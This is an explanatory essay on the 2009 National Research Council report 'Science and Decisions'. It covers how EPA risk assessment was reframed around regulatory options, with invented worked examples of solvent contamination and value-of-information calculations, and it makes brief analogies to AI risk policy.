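# Framing Risk Assessment Around the Choices Regulators Face: "Science and Decisions" (2009) and AI Risk

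## Why was risk assessment at US regulators thought to need changing?

Risk assessment is the scientific work of describing a harm, how likely it is and how large it would be. Regulators rely on it when they decide, for example, how much of an industrial solvent to allow in drinking water. Risk management is the separate job of deciding what to do about a risk, taking law, cost and values into account. Assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually began by asking how dangerous a substance was. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council committee advised the agency to begin with the actions it could take, and to design the assessment to help choose among them. Anyone who analyses the risks of artificial intelligence faces a similar choice between estimating the probability of a catastrophe and estimating how much a particular law or licence would lower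 it.

### The Red Book

Congress passed most of the EPA's governing laws in the 1970s, before risk analysis was a discipline, and the words "risk assessment" seldom appear in them. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set air standards that protect health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Toxic Substances Control Act requires it to guard against "unreasonable risk". The agency had to turn toxicology into findings on these standards that it could defend in court, because it generally carries the burden of showing that a new rule meets the legal standard.

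By the early 1980s critics were disputing many of these findings, including those on saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. In 1981 Congress ordered a study of whether to move the science from the regulators to a separate institution. The National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that advises the federal government, carried out the study and published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book.

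Its authors advised against a separate institution. The basic trouble, as they saw it, was missing data, and reorganising the assessors would not produce any. They proposed a common procedure in four steps instead. Suppose that a town's wells contain a degreasing solvent (the figures here are invented):

1. Hazard identification. Can the solvent cause the harm at all? The assessor reads the animal experiments and the studies of exposed workers, and concludes that it can cause cancer.
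2. Dose-response assessment. How does the number of cancers rise with the dose? The assessor estimates one extra cancer per 100,000 people for every microgram of solvent in a litre of the water they drink over a lifetime.
3. Exposure assessment. How much do people actually take in? The water holds 10 micrograms per litre, and 200,000 people drink it.
4. Risk characterization. The assessor puts the other steps together: 10 extra cancers per 100,000 people, so 20 in the town, with an account of how uncertain that figure is.

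Those 20 cancers are the baseline risk, the risk if nobody takes new measures. A risk-management option is any intervention that could reduce a suspected threat, and doing nothing is usually also an option. Filters that reduced the solvent to 2 micrograms per litre would prevent 16 of the cancers and leave 4. The town might also dig a new well, or just warn people. The 1983 National Academies report assigned the comparison of such options to risk management because choosing among them requires value judgments about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable.

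The weak point in the example is the second step. Nobody can directly observe one extra cancer in 100,000 people, so the assessor has extrapolated from much higher doses, often given to rats or mice, and assumed that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero. If the solvent is instead harmless below some threshold, and the town's water is under it, the estimate falls from 20 cancers to zero. Both assumptions may be scientifically respectable. The Red Book recognized that nearly every assessment depends on choices like this one, and that somebody who already favored a policy could choose the assumptions that supported it.

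The 1983 report recommended that agencies write down in advance which assumption they would use at each point where an assessment needed one, unless specific evidence told against it. These standing assumptions are now called defaults. The report also recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, so that readers could tell the scientific findings, and the policy judgments built into them, from the political and economic reasons for choosing one regulation over another. The National Research Council's "Science and Decisions" (2009) pointed out that the 1983 report had asked only for this conceptual separation.

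Some people nonetheless read the Red Book more strictly, as saying that assessors should be shielded from the decision their work would inform. The 2009 committee called this a misinterpretation, but it was an understandable one. The Red Book concentrated on protecting the integrity of the science. It said little about how to set up a good decision or how detailed an assessment needs to be for a given purpose, and its diagram showed research leading to risk assessment and risk assessment leading to risk management. Someone who treated that diagram as instructions would finish the science before thinking about options.

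The Red Book was a great success in most respects. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA from 1983 to 1985, made stronger risk assessment a main theme of his tenure. The Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Defense and international organisations came to use versions of the procedure. The 2009 committee saw no reason to change the four steps.

### Assessments that would not finish

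What had gone wrong by then was mostly a matter of time. Many of the EPA's assessments were taking 10 to 20 years, as the National Research Council committee reported in its introduction. Trichloroethylene was the worst embarrassment. It is the most common organic contaminant in groundwater, and researchers have linked it to cancer. The EPA had been working on its assessment since the 1980s, and several independent bodies had reviewed the work, among them the agency's own Science Advisory Board. In 2006 another National Research Council panel urged the EPA to finish with the data it already had. When the 2009 committee wrote, nobody expected a final version before 2010. (What happened to trichloroethylene afterwards belongs to the story of how regulators took up the committee's advice.)

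The EPA began assessing formaldehyde in 1997 and did not expect to finish before 2010 either, although the World Health Organization had by then classified it as a known human carcinogen. Meanwhile, the EPA's air office had to write an emissions rule for plywood and composite wood factories. It had no up-to-date cancer estimate from its own agency, so it used an alternative one.

The plywood case shows what delay does in practice. State and federal agencies kept making decisions without finished assessments, and the committee complained that nobody knew whether those decisions protected health. Its members thought risk assessment would become less valuable if this continued.

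The EPA's assessments took so long partly because the agency was short of money and trained staff. There were also political reasons. Several federal agencies had raised concerns about the EPA's assessments of contaminants and had gained a more formal part in the process, and some of them might have to pay for the cleanup. But much of the delay came from uncertainty, which in the words of the National Academies summary continued to "contribute to decision-making gridlock". The same data supported more than one interpretation, and the parties argued over which to accept. They often disagreed about whether the evidence on a particular chemical was good enough to replace a default assumption with a different one. For the most part, the EPA had never published general guidance on how much evidence would be enough. Such disputes can continue indefinitely, even as new studies are completed, because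 each side can always ask for another.

The committee linked this to the missing options. Assessors who do not know what decision they are supporting have no good way to tell when their estimate is precise enough. They may analyze uncertainty in elaborate detail that makes no difference to the choice, or spend years on a question that decision-makers did not need answered.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the delays alone do not establish it. Delays can also occur because an agency has too few toxicologists or because a polluter facing a large bill wants another review, and drawing up a list of options would solve neither problem. The committee's members seem to have known this. Besides the new starting point, they asked for clearer rules on defaults and called on the agency's leaders to reverse the decline in budgets, staffing and training.

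### The committee and its charge

The EPA requested the study through its National Center for Environmental Assessment. The National Research Council appointed a committee of fifteen unpaid experts in fields such as toxicology, epidemiology and biostatistics, chaired by Thomas Burke of the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health. Most of the other members came from universities, state agencies and consulting firms. One member, Adam Finkel, then at the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey, had argued in 2003 for including the full range of policy options in the analysis.

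The committee was asked to recommend improvements to the EPA's methods, some that the agency could make within 2 to 5 years and others over the next 10 to 20. Much of the request was technical, covering topics such as uncertainty, variability between people, and modelling. It did not specifically ask the committee to revise the Red Book's basic concepts, and the members decided to do so only if research from the 25 years since its publication made it necessary. Peter Preuss, the director of the centre that had requested the study, suggested a broader scope. At the committee's first meeting he asked, among other things, which alternative "risk paradigms" it should consider.

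The members gathered evidence from autumn 2006 to winter 2008 and held five public sessions to hear from EPA officials, industry, environmental organisations and academics. They proposed extending the Red Book by keeping its four steps intact within a longer, three-phase process that starts with the problem and the options.

### The forerunners

Earlier critics had also complained that assessments and decisions had drifted apart. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), written by a committee that also included Finkel, examined how the EPA assessed hazardous air pollutants. Its recommendations were mostly about technique, especially the use of defaults, which the committee found the agency had not adequately justified. But the committee also described risk assessment as "a tool, not an end in itself", and wanted the agency to spend its resources on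 information that would help managers choose among the available courses of action.

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) went much further. It argued that risk characterization, the last of the four steps, should be a "decision driven activity" whose needs shape the analysis from the start. Officials had asked how to translate a finished risk assessment into a form that decision-makers could use, and the report replied that translation was the wrong way to think about the problem. It said the science had to be suited to the decision as well as sound.

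The committee's first example was dioxin. In 1994 the EPA completed a 2,000-page reassessment of its health risks that cost $6 million. It included a 96-page risk characterization that tried to draw together an estimated $1 billion of research. The main dispute was about the dose-response relationship. If risk was assumed to rise in a straight line with dose, one form of dioxin was among the most potent carcinogens known, but on another reading of the same data it could be far less dangerous. The reassessment did not settle this dispute, and the committee asked how much settling it would have helped. Officials would mainly use the result in decisions such as where to put a waste incinerator or how to clean up a contaminated site, where dioxin is one chemical among many and cancer one harm among several. The neighbours may care more about whether their town already has more than its share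 of such sites.

The second example is closer to what the 2009 committee had in mind. The US government had spent billions of dollars studying the risks of burying nuclear waste permanently, much of it in recent years on a single site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The obvious alternative was to leave the waste in storage on the surface, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered acceptably safe well into the next century. Yet nobody had comprehensively assessed the costs and risks of continuing surface storage for some decades more, and further research on how Yucca Mountain might leak would not have provided that assessment.

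A year later the Presidential/Congressional Commission on Risk Assessment and Risk Management set out a six-stage process in which an agency should formulate the problem in a broad context, analyse the risks, define the options, make a decision, act on it, and evaluate how well the action worked. Defining the options was a formal stage, but it came after the risk analysis.

The 2009 committee acknowledged all three predecessors but said that none had moved the consideration of options to the beginning of the EPA's assessment process, which was the key procedural change it was recommending. This looks right for the 1994 report and the 1997 commission, but it is less clear for *Understanding Risk*. The 1996 National Academies committee discussed the selection of options immediately after problem formulation and before information gathering, and warned that if an assessment leaves out an option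 that one of the parties finds promising, that party is likely to see it as biased. The EPA's ecological assessors had also adopted a planning step during the 1990s in which managers framed their options before the work began. The idea was already in circulation, and the 2009 committee proposed making it a formal first step in the agency's human health assessments, of which those for trichloroethylene and formaldehyde were still unfinished.

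## What does the 2009 framework ask an assessor to do?

An EPA assessment starts when the agency learns of a sign of harm, such as a positive animal test, a suspicious cluster of disease or industrial waste in the soil. Traditionally, assessors asked how probable the harm was and how bad it would be. The National Research Council committee wanted them to start by asking what actions could reduce the hazard or people's exposure to it, and how risk assessment could help compare their merits.

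In the town with solvent in its wells, assessors would traditionally try to establish the figure of 20 cancers and, once satisfied with it, pass it to the officials in charge. Under the 2009 proposal, assessors and officials would first list the options, and the assessors would then estimate how many cancers would remain under each. They would still need the figure of 20, because that is the result of leaving the water alone. The committee defined the benefit of any other option as the present risk minus the risk that would remain.

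So the assessor still does most of the old work, and some new work too. But the list now exists before the work starts, so the assessor can use it to decide which parts to do carefully and which to do roughly or skip.

### An assessment as a designed product

The National Research Council committee thought of an assessment as a product to be designed for its users. The users it listed include the officials who make the decision, the communities and companies the decision affects, other risk assessors, and ultimately the public. They want the best available science, a broad scope, openness and a prompt answer, and an agency can't fully supply all of these at once. Suppose residents worry about a contaminant in both their food and their water. The agency could assess the water in detail and the food only briefly, or do a simpler assessment that covers both. The committee thought the simpler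 one may be preferable unless there are strong grounds for dismissing the risk from food.

The users may also work outside the EPA. The agency's drinking water assessments mostly support national standards for one contaminant at a time, but local operators choose the water source, pay for treatment plants and adjust the chemicals used in them. The committee wanted the EPA to build tools that would show these operators how each change would likely affect the total risk.

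None of these users can easily check an assessment against results. Cancers appear long after the exposure that caused them, and nobody can easily separate the effect of one regulation from everything else that happened in the meantime. So the committee put a lot of weight on how people produce an assessment. It borrowed the view from management science that a good decision must use suitable methods, apply the decision-maker's values properly and come in time, and that a lucky outcome is not enough.

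"Science and Decisions" gives timing special attention because science has no natural end point. Scientists learn to wait for replication, peer review and statistical significance before they call something established. These are good habits in a laboratory, but in a risk assessment, waiting prolongs people's exposure to the hazard and takes staff away from other hazards. The committee compared the result to iatrogenic harm, or harm caused by the doctor. A hurried or narrow assessment can also do harm by leading an agency to replace a known danger with a worse one. The committee concluded that officials should see themselves as managing uncertainty and delay as well as risk.

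The committee also counted the parts of an assessment as products, which is in slight tension with its advice to design each assessment around one decision. An estimate of how cancer risk rises with the dose of a solvent may be used in thousands of later decisions, whose options nobody could have listed when the toxicologists did the work. To address this, the committee suggested building assessments in modules that other people can reuse. That seems sensible, but some of the science then has to be good enough for decisions nobody has thought of yet.

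The evidence that more planning helps came from the EPA itself. The agency already asked its ecological assessors to begin by drawing a conceptual model, a diagram that traces a pollutant from its source to the people or animals it might harm. In one case, which the EPA described in 2002, a review of this diagram showed that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary for the problem. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the committee's more general claim that planning produces more useful assessments also rested on the EPA's own documents. The agency was also inconsistent about planning, leaving the planning stages out of its 2005 guidelines for assessing carcinogens.

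### Phase I: the problem and the options

The committee's framework has three phases. It called the first "problem formulation and scoping", and it consists of seven questions, which people can answer for the town roughly as follows:

1. What is the problem, and what is its source? Solvent has reached the wells, perhaps from an old factory dump.
2. What could anyone do about it, and has the agency considered the full range, including anything the law requires? The list might now include digging up the dump.
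3. Which assessments of risk, engineering and cost does the agency need, to describe both present conditions and the changes each option would make? Somebody has to find out how much solvent the filters remove.
4. Which impacts matter besides those on health and ecosystems? Residents may care about the price of their water.
5. How can officials use the assessments in reaching a decision?
6. When must the assessments be ready?
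7. What money and staff will they take?

The second question is the new one, and the committee wanted it answered with a wide range of options. Besides legal standards, these could include changes to a manufacturing process, warnings, economic incentives and voluntary schemes. The committee also expected people to work on the second and third questions together, since considering what analysts can assess may suggest further options.

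Phase I can end with the conclusion that no risk assessment is necessary. The agency may also find that it has very few options. If nobody knows how to treat contaminated soil, the only choice may be how much of it to dig up. Some laws also prescribe the agency's response so closely that it has almost no choice.

The committee's larger concession was that some complex problems may be best handled in the traditional order, by completing a thorough assessment of the health risks and the vulnerable groups before anyone considers controls. Its example was the Clean Air Act, one of the most important laws that the EPA administers, under which it said this approach had reduced air pollution over four decades. The case for starting with the options therefore applies to many of the agency's decisions, perhaps most, but the committee did not claim that it applies to all of them.

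Products that need approval before sale are a separate exception. For a new pesticide, long-established rules already specify which toxicity and exposure data the company must give the EPA, how the agency assesses the risk, and what counts as good enough. The committee said that these rules amount to Phase I planning and saw no need to change them. This is reasonable where the same decision recurs, because the agency can work out once what it needs to know to approve or refuse a pesticide, then apply the answer to every applicant.

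### Phase II: the assessment

Assessors begin Phase II by planning which combinations of substance, medium and population to study for present conditions and for each option. One combination might be solvent in tap water drunk by children. They also decide how much of the result to express in numbers, what to do if crucial data are missing, and when outside experts will review the work. Finally, they arrange to exchange information with the engineers and economists studying the same options.

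The assessor then works through the four steps of the Red Book. Hazard identification and dose-response assessment stay much as they were, because the solvent is equally toxic whatever the town decides. Exposure assessment changes more, because the assessor now estimates both how much solvent people take in at present and how much they would take in under each option. For this, the assessor needs the engineers to judge how well each option would work and say how sure they are. In risk characterization, the assessor reports how each option changes the risk, which groups benefit, and whether any risk goes up. For example, some treatments that kill microbes in drinking water leave toxic by-products. The economists also estimate what each option costs, and the committee asked them to include the costs of doing nothing.

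Assessors have to decide how much to say about what they don't know. The committee distinguished uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that better data can reduce, from variability, a real difference between people that better data can describe but not reduce. An assessor can address either in a sentence or run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values. In its chapter on the subject, *Uncertainty and Variability* (National Academies Press), the committee noted that there were several useful guides to carrying out such analyses but none on how detailed and rigorous an analysis a given assessment needs, which it considered a critical gap.

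The committee said that the decision should determine how detailed a risk assessment is. According to the National Academies Press summary, a given level of detail is "appropriate only to the extent that it is needed" to inform a specific decision. The committee advised the EPA to define several tiers of analysis, from simple to elaborate, and to choose among them when planning an assessment.

Some established work looks wasteful under this rule. The EPA puts substantial resources into deciding whether a chemical is a known human carcinogen or only a likely one, and experts can argue about a single classification for a long time. Yet in many regulatory settings the agency calculates the risk the same way in both cases. The committee saw no reason to spend time on the distinction unless somebody could say, preferably at the design stage, why it was needed for a particular decision.

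The same rule can also require more detail than assessors would otherwise provide. People who live beside a busy road may face a much higher risk from some vehicle emissions than the average resident of their city. An average may be good enough if the only option is a national fuel standard, but officials considering rules on where to build schools need to know how the risk varies from street to street.

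The committee thought that "unknown unknowns", the factors an assessor isn't aware of, were among the more significant uncertainties in the EPA's assessments. Standard quantitative methods cannot capture them at any tier of analysis. The committee's only suggestion was to work interactively, so that people can detect mistakes early and correct them.

Phase II ends with a check that the committee called confirmation of utility. The questions are whether the assessors produced what the plan called for, whether outside experts have reviewed the work and the assessors have dealt with every comment, and whether there is enough information to distinguish among the options. In the National Research Council flowchart, a "yes" leads to the decision and a "no" leads back to the planning stage.

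Suppose (these figures are invented too) that the assessors expect 4 cancers to remain if the town installs filters, and anywhere from 0 to 12 if it digs a new well, because nobody has tested the deeper groundwater. They cannot say which option is better, however good their toxicology is. So they go back and add test drilling to the plan, then compare the options again. The traditional procedure did not require anyone to ask whether an assessment could show which option was better, and a report that could not show this could still pass peer review.

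The flowchart doesn't limit the number of rounds, so the Phase I deadline has to end them. If two options still look equally good on risk at that point, officials can choose between them on cost or other grounds.

### Phase III: the decision

Risk management comes last, as it did in the Red Book, but officials now receive a comparison of the options. They consider each option's health and environmental benefits, cost and feasibility, along with the legal requirements, and then ask whether any option is better than no intervention with enough certainty to justify acting. How much certainty is enough depends on the officials' preferences, and the committee did not try to specify it.

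They also have to choose a criterion for comparing the options. The committee mentioned the total benefit to the population, the reduction of a risk below some negligible level, and fairness. These can lead to different choices. Suppose 50 people outside the town drink from private wells with 500 micrograms of solvent per litre. Under the same assumptions as before, each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of getting cancer from the water, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a resident of the town, but the expected number of cases among all 50 is a quarter of one case. An official who wants to prevent the most cases will pay for the town's filters first, while one who thinks nobody should face a risk as high as 1 in 200 will start with the private wells. The assessors can supply all these numbers, but they have no scientific basis for saying which official is right.

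After making a decision, the officials justify it on scientific, economic and legal grounds. The committee considered it essential that they include an explanation of how the uncertainties influenced the decision. The officials also decide how to carry out and communicate the decision, and whether to check later that it worked.

### Residents, companies and deadlines

The committee wanted people outside the agency to take part in all three phases. US law already lets the public comment on proposed regulations, but only in formal rule-making and usually near the end. The committee asked the EPA to set up a formal process for collecting views from the start, with some incentive for poorer communities to take part. It expected residents to find it easier to join a discussion of options than one about a chemical's potency or its movement through the air. Residents may also know things that the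 assessors don't, such as whether their neighbours would really change the filters.

Each round of consultation would have a time limit, so that it could not delay the decision. The committee did not think everybody had to agree on the scope of an assessment before the work began, and it said that waiting for consensus was not necessarily in the public interest. Residents, companies and officials could all propose options, but the assessors would evaluate them under the agency's scientific guidelines, whatever result anybody preferred. The committee tried to answer some concerns in advance, including that these preferences might influence the evaluation anyway and that weaker groups might not get their options onto the list.

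### Locally and globally optimal decisions

The committee called a decision "locally optimal" if it is the best way to deal with one particular substance. It thought a list of options would help even with this limited aim, partly because the list discourages analysts from averaging two incompatible models of the risk into a single misleading number. To find a more ambitious "globally optimal" decision, the agency asks what purpose the substance serves and looks for the way to serve that purpose with the least total risk.

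The idea comes partly from life-cycle assessment, a method for adding up the effects of a product from raw material to disposal. Life-cycle analysts first define a functional unit, such as one kilowatt-hour of electricity, and then compare ways of supplying it.

In one of the committee's examples, a company wants to build a power station for periods of peak demand in a low-income neighbourhood that already has other sources of similar pollution. In a conventional assessment, the company's analysts check whether the plant would break air quality standards or expose anyone to a risk of more than one in a million from toxic air pollutants. The residents suspect that somebody has manipulated the figures, and the two sides argue about how the analysts modelled the movement of the smoke. Whoever wins, the assessment has compared building the plant only with not building it.

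Under the framework, the regulator would first ask what the plant is for. If the aim is to cover a shortfall in supply at peak times, the region could instead save energy, store it, run its existing plants for longer, or build a different kind of plant elsewhere. The regulator would compare the options, including doing nothing, on health, cost, fairness and the probability of blackouts. A clear estimate of the blackouts that doing nothing would cause might persuade some residents that the region needs new capacity. The regulator might still choose to have the plant built in the same neighbourhood. The committee admitted that the residents would then be unhappy, but they would at least know that the criteria had been set before the decision.

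A regulator often lacks the power to act on a comparison this wide. The committee accepted that globally optimal decisions might exceed the EPA's legal authority, and hoped the agency would then cooperate with others.

### Methylene chloride

Another of the National Research Council committee's examples is methylene chloride, a common solvent that manufacturers have used to assemble foam products and maintenance crews have used to strip paint from aircraft. It damages the nervous system, causes cancer in rodents, and increases the formation of carboxyhaemoglobin, the compound that carbon monoxide forms in the blood. The committee based the case loosely on what US regulators did about the solvent in the 1990s. It acknowledged that all its cases were "stylized" and "perhaps caricatures" of existing practice, so they illustrate how the procedure works but are not evidence that it works better.

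In a conventional assessment, the assessors would work out the concentration of methylene chloride in outdoor air that keeps the risk below a chosen threshold, and the EPA would make that concentration the limit. Companies could then comply in ways that help nobody, such as switching to a more toxic, unregulated solvent, or changing their production so that less vapour leaves through the chimney and more stays in the workshop. Some people in the aircraft sector also alleged that companies might comply by stripping and repainting planes less often, which could make the planes less safe.

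The agency could also skip the risk calculation and require good equipment. The Clean Air Act takes this approach for some air pollutants and bases the requirement on the average performance of the best 12% of existing sources. Analysts then only need to rank the available controls by efficiency. But nobody has checked whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether the benefits justify the cost. A company can also still respond by changing solvents.

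In the committee's version, the agencies first agree that the goal is to minimise the total harm from making and using the products that now depend on methylene chloride. The assessors then compare the remaining risk and the cost under each of several ways of doing the job. The committee gave no figures, so the ones below are invented. They show the cancers that assessors might expect over 40 years from one large repainting business.

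| Option | Cancers among neighbours | Cancers among workers | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 6 | none |
| Keep the vapour inside the hangar | 1 | 11 | $0.5 million |
| Ventilate the work area and trap the vapour in carbon filters | 1 | 2 | $2 million |
| Remove the paint with an abrasive | 0 | 1 | $3 million |

If an assessor looks only at outdoor air, and so counts only the neighbours' cancers, keeping the vapour in the hangar looks as good as installing ventilation and costs a quarter as much. If the assessor also counts the workers, keeping the vapour in is worse than doing nothing, with 12 cancers against 10. The abrasive does best on health, although somebody would have to find out what the workers breathe in while they use it (the 1 in the table stands for that). It prevents two more cancers than ventilation and costs $40 million more over the 40 years,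 or $20 million for each additional cancer prevented. Whether to pay that is a question for Phase III.

The committee guessed that the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, might agree on ventilation and carbon filters for foam assembly and on a non-toxic abrasive for aircraft. These solutions are attractive partly because neither depends on which solvent a company would otherwise use. The filters would also catch a similar substitute, and the abrasive replaces the solvent altogether. Regulators did consider methylene chloride again, and their actions are a better test of these ideas than a stylized case.

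The committee then widened the question by treating paint as only a means to air travel. The options might then include changing the incentives to repaint so often, or coating planes instead of painting them, which would save fuel. Someone might go further and propose ways to reduce the need for air travel. Each step could in principle uncover a better option, but it also adds work and moves the decision further from what the EPA has the power to do. The committee had no rule for where to stop. It left the scope to the participants, within the limits of their time, so two groups could both follow the three phases correctly and compare quite different options.

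## When does comparing options take less knowledge than estimating the risk?

The committee expected a list of options to help assessors see when they could stop assessing. This only works if they can tell which option is best before toxicologists have settled the science. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, explains fairly exactly when they can. Cost-benefit analysts normally pick the option with the largest expected net benefit, according to the National Academies' *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty* (2013). They calculate this by subtracting an option's costs from its benefits in each possible outcome, multiplying by the probability of that outcome, and adding up the results.

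### The break-even reduction

Suppose an official is considering one measure against one possible loss. The measure is worth taking when

risk reduction × loss > cost

where the risk reduction is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of the loss. Dividing both sides by the loss gives the smallest reduction that justifies the cost:

break-even reduction = cost ÷ loss

A measure that costs $120 million and protects against a loss of $1 billion has to lower the probability of that loss by at least 12 percentage points to be worth its cost. The official needs to know whether the reduction is more or less than 12 points, but doesn't need to know whether it is 15 or 40. Analysts can also divide the cost by the loss for a measure against an AI catastrophe, although the reduction in probability is much harder to estimate.

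The calculation takes a little longer with several options. Suppose there is a probability p that a substance kills 100 people a year, and otherwise it kills nobody (the figures are invented). Officials value each death averted at $10 million. They can do nothing, impose controls that cost $120 million a year and prevent half of the deaths, or impose a ban that costs $500 million a year and prevents all of them. The table shows the net benefit of each option in millions of dollars a year.

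| Option | If the substance is harmless | If it kills 100 a year | Expected, at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controls | -120 | +380 | +30 |
| Ban | -500 | +500 | -200 |

Controls are the best option at p = 0.3, and they remain the best as long as p is between 0.24 and 0.76. Halving the deaths lowers the expected loss by as much as halving their probability would, so controls reduce the risk by p/2. They beat doing nothing when p/2 exceeds 0.12. A ban costs another $380 million and removes the other half of the risk, so it beats controls only when p/2 exceeds 0.38.

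Comparing each option only with doing nothing can easily lead to the wrong choice. At p = 0.6, a ban has an expected net benefit of $100 million over doing nothing, but controls would bring $180 million.

The best option changes at two switching points, where p is 0.24 and 0.76. One toxicologist might put p at 0.3 and expect 30 deaths a year, while another puts it at 0.7 and expects 70. Despite this disagreement, on these figures both should recommend controls, and an agency that is confident p lies between the switching points can stop refining its estimate. The National Academies Press chapter on uncertainty says more generally that the analysis can end if rough bounds are enough to identify one course of action as clearly better than the others.

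The switching points also depend on how much officials value a death averted, which more toxicology cannot determine. If they valued it at $7 million, a ban would not be the best option at any value of p, and controls would be better than doing nothing only if p were above about 0.34. At p = 0.3, the agency should then do nothing.

In some comparisons the assessor needs to know even less. Suppose the town with solvent in its wells can buy either of two filters at the same price, and one removes 80% of the solvent while the other removes 60%. The first filter is better whether the solvent causes 20 cancers or 2,000, because uncertainty about the solvent's toxicity affects both filters in the same way. If the better filter costs more, however, the town has to weigh the extra cost against the number of extra cancers it would prevent, which depends on the toxicity.

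### What a study is worth

Research on the substance can still be valuable when p lies between the switching points. The value of information is the amount by which the expected result of a decision improves if someone resolves an uncertainty first. Suppose the officials could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the substance kills. There is a 70% chance that they would find it harmless, do nothing and gain nothing, and a 30% chance that they would find it lethal, ban it and gain $500 million. On average they would gain $150 million, compared with $30 million if they chose controls without knowing. The answer is therefore worth $120 million for a single year's decision.

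This is consistent with the advice to stop refining p, because a better estimate can leave the decision unchanged. If further work moves p from 0.3 to 0.4, the agency keeps the controls and gains nothing. A certain answer always changes the decision. If the substance is harmless, the agency saves the $120 million it would have spent on controls. If the substance is lethal, the agency switches to a ban, which is also $120 million better than controls. So the agency should judge a proposed study by whether it could push p past a switching point, and by how much the agency would gain from changing its decision.

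Real studies rarely give a certain answer. In 1986, Lester Lave and Gilbert Omenn examined the cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity in *Nature*. Two years later, they and two colleagues examined the information value of the rodent bioassay, in which scientists dose rats or mice for most of their lives and count the tumours. *The Design of Risk Assessments*, the third chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, cites both papers among the academic applications of the method. Tests like these cost money and can give wrong answers, so they are worth running only if they improve a regulator's choices by more than they cost.

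In the invented example, suppose a test is right 80% of the time, for lethal and harmless substances alike, and the agency starts from p = 0.3. Out of 100 substances, 30 are lethal, and the test correctly flags 24 of them. It also wrongly flags 14 of the 70 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises p to 24 in 38, or about 0.63, and the agency keeps the controls. A negative result lowers p to 6 in 62, or about 0.10, and the agency drops them. Using the test raises the expected net benefit from $30 million to about $74 million, so it is worth about $44 million. Neither result would justify a ban, so all of this gain comes from the cases where the agency avoids paying for controls.

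Now suppose the agency starts from p = 0.5 and the test is right 70% of the time. The result moves p to either 0.7 or 0.3. The agency chooses controls in both cases, so the test is worth nothing, even though everyone has learned something about the substance. A modest gain in accuracy, to 80%, would make the test worth $20 million, because p would move to 0.8 or 0.2, just past the switching points.

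The committee described the general method in four steps:

1. Find the best option on present knowledge.
2. For each possible result of a study, ask whether officials would change their choice.
3. Multiply the gain from each change by the probability of the result that would cause it, and count zero wherever the choice stays the same.
4. Subtract the cost of the study, including any harm from the delay.

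Under this method, a study that scientists rightly consider important can have a value of zero. In one of the committee's hypothetical cases, officials are deciding whether to ban an old technology, and a small survey of how many businesses still use it is more valuable than a large, well-designed scientific study. Scientists might not think of the survey, because they tend to overvalue information from their own discipline and undervalue anything they couldn't publish, as the committee remarked. The method also explains why the committee saw little point in separating known carcinogens from likely ones, although the committee acknowledged that the EPA might want the distinction for other reasons, such as good scientific practice or simpler communication.

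Without a list of options, an analyst can't complete even the first step of a value-of-information analysis, so assessors can't use the method to decide when to stop. This is the committee's best argument for listing the options early, because it follows from the definition of the value of information and doesn't depend on how well the EPA is run.

The fourth step can change the result a great deal. An agency that does nothing while it waits for a study gives up the $30 million a year that controls would bring on average. Over ten years that comes to $300 million and 150 expected deaths. The agency can avoid this by imposing the controls at once and reconsidering when the study is finished, provided that it can undo them. Companies that had to build an expensive plant won't get their money back if the substance turns out to be harmless. The National Academies appendix on uncertainty warns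 that when a policy is irreversible or very costly to reverse, choosing by expected values may be highly inadvisable, and it may be better to give extra weight to the bad outcomes. An analyst can partly address this by counting the freedom to change course as a benefit of the options that preserve it.

### Why regulators seldom do the full calculation

In 2009 hardly anyone in environmental regulation was using the method for real decisions. The committee called its applications "sporadic and somewhat academic", relying on a 2004 review by Fumie Yokota and Kimberly Thompson that found many technically sophisticated papers but a lack of real applications. The barriers they listed included a lack of official guidance, disagreement about what value to put on health outcomes, and managers who had little experience with probabilities.

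The committee added several difficulties. The calculation is hard for imperfect studies, and almost all studies are imperfect. It requires a probability distribution for what people believe now, which often nobody has written down. The analyst also has to make a strong assumption about what officials would do with each result. If the officials in the example would keep the controls even after a negative test, perhaps because they fear being blamed if the test were wrong, the $44 million falls to zero.

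So the committee recommended the full calculation only for highly quantified decisions with very high stakes and clear decision rules, particularly where delay is dangerous. It expected few assessments to qualify. For the rest, it asked the EPA to develop a less quantitative version, in which the person proposing a study would explain how the result might change the decision and why the new decision would be better. An assessor could write this explanation in a paragraph, and it would probably provide most of the benefit of the full calculation, which is mainly to identify studies that could not change the decision.

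Assessors can also check with little effort which uncertainties deserve attention. To make a tornado diagram, they vary one input at a time, hold the others fixed, and see which one changes the result most. The committee suggested this for the risk estimate, but it also works for net benefits. If p in the example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected net benefit of controls ranges from minus $70 million to plus $130 million. If instead the controls might prevent between 45% and 55% of deaths, it ranges only from $15 million to $45 million. Only the uncertainty about p could reverse the choice between controls and doing nothing, so it would be a mistake to spend the research budget on measuring the controls more precisely.

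### Averaging two theories

The example involves two incompatible theories. Under one, the substance kills 100 people a year, and under the other it kills nobody. An assessor under pressure to give a single figure might multiply 100 by the first theory's probability, 0.3, and report a "best estimate" of 30 deaths a year. The committee warned against such averaging because neither theory predicts 30 deaths, and officials who plan for 30 may choose a policy that is wrong under both.

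The committee distinguished two procedures with similar names. In expected-value decision-making, the analyst predicts each option's outcome under each theory, then averages those outcomes across the theories. In decision-making by expected value, the analyst averages the theories first, then looks for the option that best suits the average.

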